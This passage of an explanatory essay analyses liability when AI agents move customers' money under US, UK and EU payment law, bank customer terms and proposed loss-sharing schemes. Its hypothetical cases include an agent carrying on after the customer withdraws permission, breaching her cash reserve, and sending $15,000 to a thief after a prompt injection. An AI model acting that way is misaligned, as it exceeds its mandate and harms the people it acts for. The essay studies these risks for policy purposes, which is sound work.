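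Withdrawing the agent's permission protects the customer only if she tells the bank. If she presses "stop" only in the supplier's app and the agent carries on, the bank may still treat the agent's payments as hers. She can notify the bank in person, by telephone or in writing, and the notice counts once she has taken reasonable steps to give the necessary information, even if no employee has read it. The stop button in the household's mandate should therefore notify the bank as well as the agent. The supplier could probably send that notice for her, since Regulation E lets a third party report an unauthorised transfer on a customer's behalf, although the bank may ask for documents.

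Regulation E also covers the bank's own mistakes. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* lists an incorrect transfer among the errors a customer can claim for. If the agent requests a $1,500 transfer and the bank sends $15,000, the bank has to correct it, but if the agent requests $15,000 by mistake, the bank has followed its instructions correctly.

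Wire transfers follow different rules, which favour the bank. According to Goodwin's alert on Mondaq, a bank and its customer can agree in advance on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank then follows it in good faith, the customer is generally liable for a wire even if nobody authorised it. An agent that has a choice should avoid wires for large payments to new accounts.

### Credit cards

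The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit card customer's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Under these rules, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is allowed to act for her, even if she privately told that person not to.

In a 1991 case, Towers World Airways had given a pilot a card to buy fuel for a jet that its executives used. He also used the card to buy about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights, purchases the company said he had no permission to make. A federal appeals court held the company liable because fuel sellers had no reason to doubt a pilot who presented a valid card for the right aircraft. A shop could make the same argument about an agent with valid card details.

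The argument would be weaker if the seller could see the agent's limits. A seller that receives a mandate for "these shoes for under $100" can't reasonably believe the agent is allowed to spend $150. Machine-readable mandates could therefore change who bears a loss and help prove what happened.

A card also lets the customer dispute a purchase that she did authorise, if she did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. The card issuer must investigate, and it credits her account if the claim is valid. The merchant usually bears the loss, because the issuer can reclaim the money through a chargeback. The customer has a claim if her agent ordered size 8 shoes and size 6 arrived, but probably not if the right pair arrived and the agent had paid $99 for shoes that cost $60 elsewhere.

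The alert on Mondaq warns that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice may describe it as a delivery problem. Merchants have started to protect themselves. Target's customer agreement now treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

Card networks often go further than the law and promise customers zero liability for unauthorised payments. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the issuer can pass the loss to the merchant's side unless the merchant can show proper authorisation, which is harder to do when software placed the order. These rules make a card safer than a bank transfer when an agent shops, but they don't help when it moves $15,000 into savings.

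### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In Britain and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she agreed with her bank. The bank can't prove her consent merely by showing that someone used the right password. If she did not consent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to pay the first £35 in Britain, or €50 in the EU, when someone misuses lost or stolen credentials. She normally has 13 months to report the payment, but must do so without undue delay once she knows about it.

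She can lose this protection through gross negligence or by deliberately failing to keep her credentials safe. A bank might argue that she loses it by giving her password to an unregulated agent. The American rules protect a careless customer more, but the British and European rules protect her better if the agent works through an authorised payment firm. Using such a firm does not breach her duty to protect her credentials. Her bank refunds an unauthorised payment first, then recovers the money from the payment firm if that firm was responsible.

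Suppose a customer authorises the firm that supplies her agent to transfer up to £5,000 a month to her own savings account. If the agent transfers £15,000, she should get a refund, because she didn't consent to that amount. It is less clear whether she should get one if the agent transfers £4,000 but takes her balance below a minimum she set only in the supplier's app, because the payment was within the limit the bank knew about and she still has the money.

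Britain also protects people who authorise a payment because a criminal has tricked them. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim, when the money moves between UK accounts through the main bank-transfer systems. The sending and receiving firms share the cost equally. A customer can lose this protection through gross negligence, unless she was vulnerable to the scam.

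This scheme applies when a criminal deceives a consumer, but in a prompt injection the criminal manipulates her software agent. If the payment was unauthorised, she can use the ordinary refund rules. However, a bank could argue that she authorised the payment by authorising the agent, and that nobody deceived her, which would leave her without either protection. The regulator could prevent this by stating that manipulating a consumer's agent counts as deceiving the consumer.

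The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation may deal with the problem more directly. Under the political agreement of November 2025, a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes would count as unauthorised, and the payment firm would have to cover it. That description fits a prompt injection quite well, but the regulation is not yet in force, and courts would still have to decide whether planting text amounts to initiating a payment.

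### What the American banks' new terms say

Wells Fargo, Chase and Citi have all written into their customer agreements that an agent acts for the customer:

| Bank | In force | Acts the bank may treat as the customer's own | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | All transactions by her agent, including those beyond its authority | She must keep proof that she withdrew permission; the bank has no duty to monitor agents |
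| Chase | 27 October 2026 | A third party's acts, including mistakes and unintended payments | Third parties may not log in with her credentials |
| Citi | November 2026 | Her agent's acts, and those of anyone who gets her credentials through it | The bank has no duty to investigate whether the agent disobeyed her |

Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that an agent's requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you". National Law Review describes stricter terms, in which a new section treats every transaction by an agent as authorised and customers use agents at their own risk. The details of the Chase and Citi terms come from More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*.

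Banks made customers responsible for other people's access long before they mentioned AI. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats everything a customer's human delegate does as authorised, including transactions that the customer "did not want or intend". A version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions* without a section on AI treats any access with a valid password as authorised, whoever uses it. The new terms on AI mostly extend these clauses to software.

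Wells Fargo's demand for proof is newer. According to Realtid, the trade paper American Banker believes that no other bank had tied a customer's liability to proof that she withdrew an agent's access. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do. That is a fair reason to require notice, but a weaker reason to require proof of what the customer told the agent's supplier, because liability under Regulation E depends on what she told the bank.

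Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could show that she had ordered her agent to stop and it carried on. If she had also told the bank, the answer under Regulation E is fairly clear. The agent no longer had permission, so its later transfers were unauthorised and she should not have to pay for them.

The banks are more generous when customers use the bank's own AI. TechRadar reports that Citi's customers take on no extra liability by using its tools. This is reasonable insofar as Citi controls those tools and can fix them. It also gives customers a reason to prefer the bank's agent even if an outside one would find them a better savings rate.

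### Why a contract can't remove statutory rights

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, an agreement can't waive the rights the Act gives a consumer. A bank can promise its customer more protection than Regulation E requires, but not less. The Wells Fargo and Chase terms apply only as far as the law allows, and Citi's refusal to investigate is also subject to applicable law.

Citi's clause on leaked credentials is the most likely to conflict with the regulation. If hackers broke into the supplier's system, stole the customer's password and took $15,000, Citi's terms would treat the theft as her own act. But the CFPB treats a transfer made with credentials stolen in a data breach as unauthorised, and MundoNow's *Agentes de IA en cuentas bancarias* (2026) notes that this can apply when the criminal stole them from a third party. She should therefore owe $50 if she reports the theft in time,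 regardless of Citi's terms.

The new terms probably make little difference when the agent itself made the payment, because Regulation E already tends to put that loss on the customer. The terms matter more where the law is uncertain, as it is for prompt injection, because a bank can point to them when it rejects a claim. They may also discourage valid claims. A customer whose password was stolen may read that she is responsible for everything and never ask for her money back.

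Jamie Dimon told customers who use outside agents that "there's a liability transfer". That is partly true, but liability shifts mainly because the customer gave someone access, not because of the contract.

### The four failures under these rules

The next table assumes that the household's agent had the customer's permission to make transfers. It mainly follows US law.

| Failure | Who bears the loss first | Who might recover it | What is unclear |
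|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 goes to a thief | The customer, if the bank treats the payment as authorised; otherwise the bank | The customer from her supplier; whoever paid from the thief, if anyone can find him | Whether the thief or the agent initiated the payment |
| The agent breaches the reserve and a bill bounces | The customer, who owes the fees | The customer from her supplier, because the agent broke an explicit limit | Whether the supplier's terms exclude or limit the claim |
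| The agent locks up the money for a year | The customer, who loses about $155 in the earlier illustration | The customer from her supplier, if it should have asked about access | Whether quick access was an unstated condition of her instruction |
| The agent picks an account that pays commission | The customer, who loses $60 a year | The customer from her supplier, if it misled her or owed her loyalty | Whether it owed that duty, and what it would have chosen without commission |

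Refund rules help only with the theft. In the other three cases, the money went into an account in the customer's own name. Because she received a benefit, the transfer can't count as unauthorised under Regulation E, even if the agent ignored all her instructions.

For those losses she has to claim against the supplier, and no statute deals specifically with such claims. According to the alert on Mondaq, courts will probably decide them case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The breached reserve should be the easiest to prove, because $1,500 is less than $3,000. The fixed deposit is much harder, because the agent followed her literal words. She would have to persuade a court that any sensible helper would have asked when she might need the money.

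The supplier may also have limited its liability in its terms. Consumer law in Britain and the EU can strike out unfair terms, while American law usually gives companies more freedom. And the sums are often too small to justify hiring a lawyer, as when a customer has lost $60.

### Who should bear the loss

On 22 September 2026, six banks (ASB, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest) published principles for shopping by AI agents. As quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), the banks call the present allocation of liability "unclear and inefficient" and say that disputes don't involve all the relevant parties. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, which followed a symposium the American trade group held in 2025, warns that customers could be liable for agents' mistakes and that newer payment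 methods may protect them less.

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When an agent causes the loss, it also matters who can insure against it and whether protecting customers would make them careless. To compare ways of assigning the loss, suppose that one household in 1,000 loses $15,000 to prompt injection each year, an average of $15 per household.

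| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost per household | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Stronger filters and payee checks | $2 | Falls from $15 to $3 |
| Bank, once the supplier has acted | One-day hold on first payments to new accounts | $1 | Falls from $3 to $1.50 |
| Customer, if nobody else acts | Two minutes a month checking payments, at $30 an hour | $12 | Falls from $15 to $6 |

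The best argument for making the customer pay is that she chose the agent, often against her bank's advice, and gets the extra interest it earns. Only she knows that her car is old or that she may need the money. If the bank refunded every loss, customers who never use agents would pay for those who do, and she could pick the riskiest agent at no cost to herself.

This argument works well for the fixed deposit if the supplier asked a sensible question and the customer answered it wrongly, but it works badly for theft. In the example, her checks cost $12 a year and save only $9, and she can't see which supplier has the better filters. She is also the least able to absorb a $15,000 loss, since a household can rarely buy insurance against its own software. Making her pay a small excess would give her a reason to be careful without ruining her.

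In the Yonder survey, the people most willing to let an AI act alone often overestimated their protection. This doesn't prove that protection makes people careless, but it suggests that a refund scheme should require customers to keep basic limits in place.

The bank holds the money, can delay a suspicious payment and can see if many customers are suddenly paying the same new account. It already refunds unauthorised transfers and can spread the cost over millions of customers. It is also the obvious place for the customer to ask for help.

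The bank didn't choose the customer's agent and usually can't see its mandate. Making banks pay for every mistake by an outside agent would give them a strong reason to block all such agents, and would leave suppliers little reason to spend $2 on better filters. Bank liability makes most sense for theft through an interface the bank offers, because there it can set limits and refuse agents that fail its tests.

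**The supplier** designs the agent, chooses the model and keeps the logs. In the example, it can prevent most thefts for $2. If it had to pay for the remaining thefts, it could add about $3 a year to its price, and customers would then see part of the cost of a risky agent before choosing it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate", and he opposed exempting AI labs from liability, FedScoop reports. His statement concerned AI developers in general and doesn't settle how a developer and a supplier should share the cost when they are different companies, or whether a bank must refund the customer first. A Treasury nominee, Rebekah Jurata, later declined to tell a Senate committee who should pay for an unauthorised transfer by a "rogue AI agent".

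A supplier can also face many losses at once. If a faulty update led to the theft of $15,000 from each of 1% of a million households, the bill would be $150 million, enough to bankrupt a small company. Making suppliers liable therefore helps little unless they have insurance or enough capital to pay. The UK and the EU already require firms that start payments from customers' bank accounts to hold professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee. Insurers would probably ask about security tests and payment limits, which would give suppliers another reason to adopt both.

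Strict liability should not cover every disappointing choice. Otherwise, a customer with a fixed deposit could keep her interest if rates fell and claim compensation if they rose. The supplier should pay when the agent breaches the mandate, when it follows an attacker's instructions, or when the supplier left out a question it clearly should have asked.

Several parties may each have had a chance to stop a theft, and making only one of them pay can leave the others with less reason to take cheap precautions. A shared scheme would divide the loss among them. Payment networks can bind banks, merchants and registered suppliers to such a scheme through their rules, much faster than legislatures can write new laws.

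Splitting every loss equally, however, can discourage the bank from preventing losses. In the example, the bank's one-day hold costs $1 and prevents $1.50 of losses. If the bank bears only half of each loss, the hold saves it 75 cents, which is less than the hold costs, so the bank won't use it. A better rule would require the hold and make a bank that skipped it pay the full loss from any theft the hold would have stopped. The bank would then save $1.50 by spending $1.

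In October 2015, American card networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops to whichever side had not adopted chip technology, the card issuer's or the merchant's. A similar rule for agents could make the agent's supplier pay if it didn't check a payee against the customer's mandate, and the bank pay if it ignored the customer's withdrawal of permission. If everyone followed the rules and a thief still succeeded, it seems best for the supplier to bear the loss by default, backed by insurance.

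Network rules have limits too. The companies that write them may protect their members at the expense of consumers, who have no vote. The rules may not cover ordinary bank transfers, which the household uses to move its savings. If the insurance requirement is too high, they could also exclude good agents made by small suppliers. A legal minimum of protection for consumers, combined with network rules that divide the cost among firms, would deal with the first two problems better than either could alone.

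### What a customer needs to make a claim

The customer first needs a record of the mandate, the agent's proposal, what she approved and what the bank paid, with the time of each. A record of when she told the bank to stop accepting the agent is just as important, because her liability may drop from $15,000 to nothing at that moment. If she tells the bank by phone, she should also send a written message and keep a copy. She can't create most of the other records herself, so the supplier should have to give her copies that she can read and her bank can verify.

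The customer also needs one place to complain. At present the bank may blame the agent, the agent's supplier may blame the model's developer, and each may ask her for evidence that another company holds. The British and European arrangement for payment firms is better, because the bank deals with the customer first and recovers the money afterwards. The bank could likewise take all complaints about payments made by agents, and pass complaints about an agent's poor choice of account to the supplier.

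If the firms reject a British customer's claim, she can complain about her bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, usually within six months of the bank's final response. She may not be able to complain there about an unregulated supplier. A customer in the United States can complain to the CFPB, but it doesn't decide individual disputes as the Ombudsman does. Wells Fargo's May 2026 agreement also requires binding arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions. This makes small losses especially hard to recover, because 10,000 customers who each lost $60 can't combine their claims in one lawsuit.

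Finally, the customer needs a deadline. Regulation E normally gives a bank ten business days to investigate an error, or up to 45 days (90 in some cases, such as debit-card purchases) if it provisionally credits the customer's account. The supplier has no matching deadline for handing over the agent's records. A shared scheme could give it five business days and presume that the agent had exceeded its mandate if the records were late. The customer would then get her refund while the firms argued about who should pay for it.
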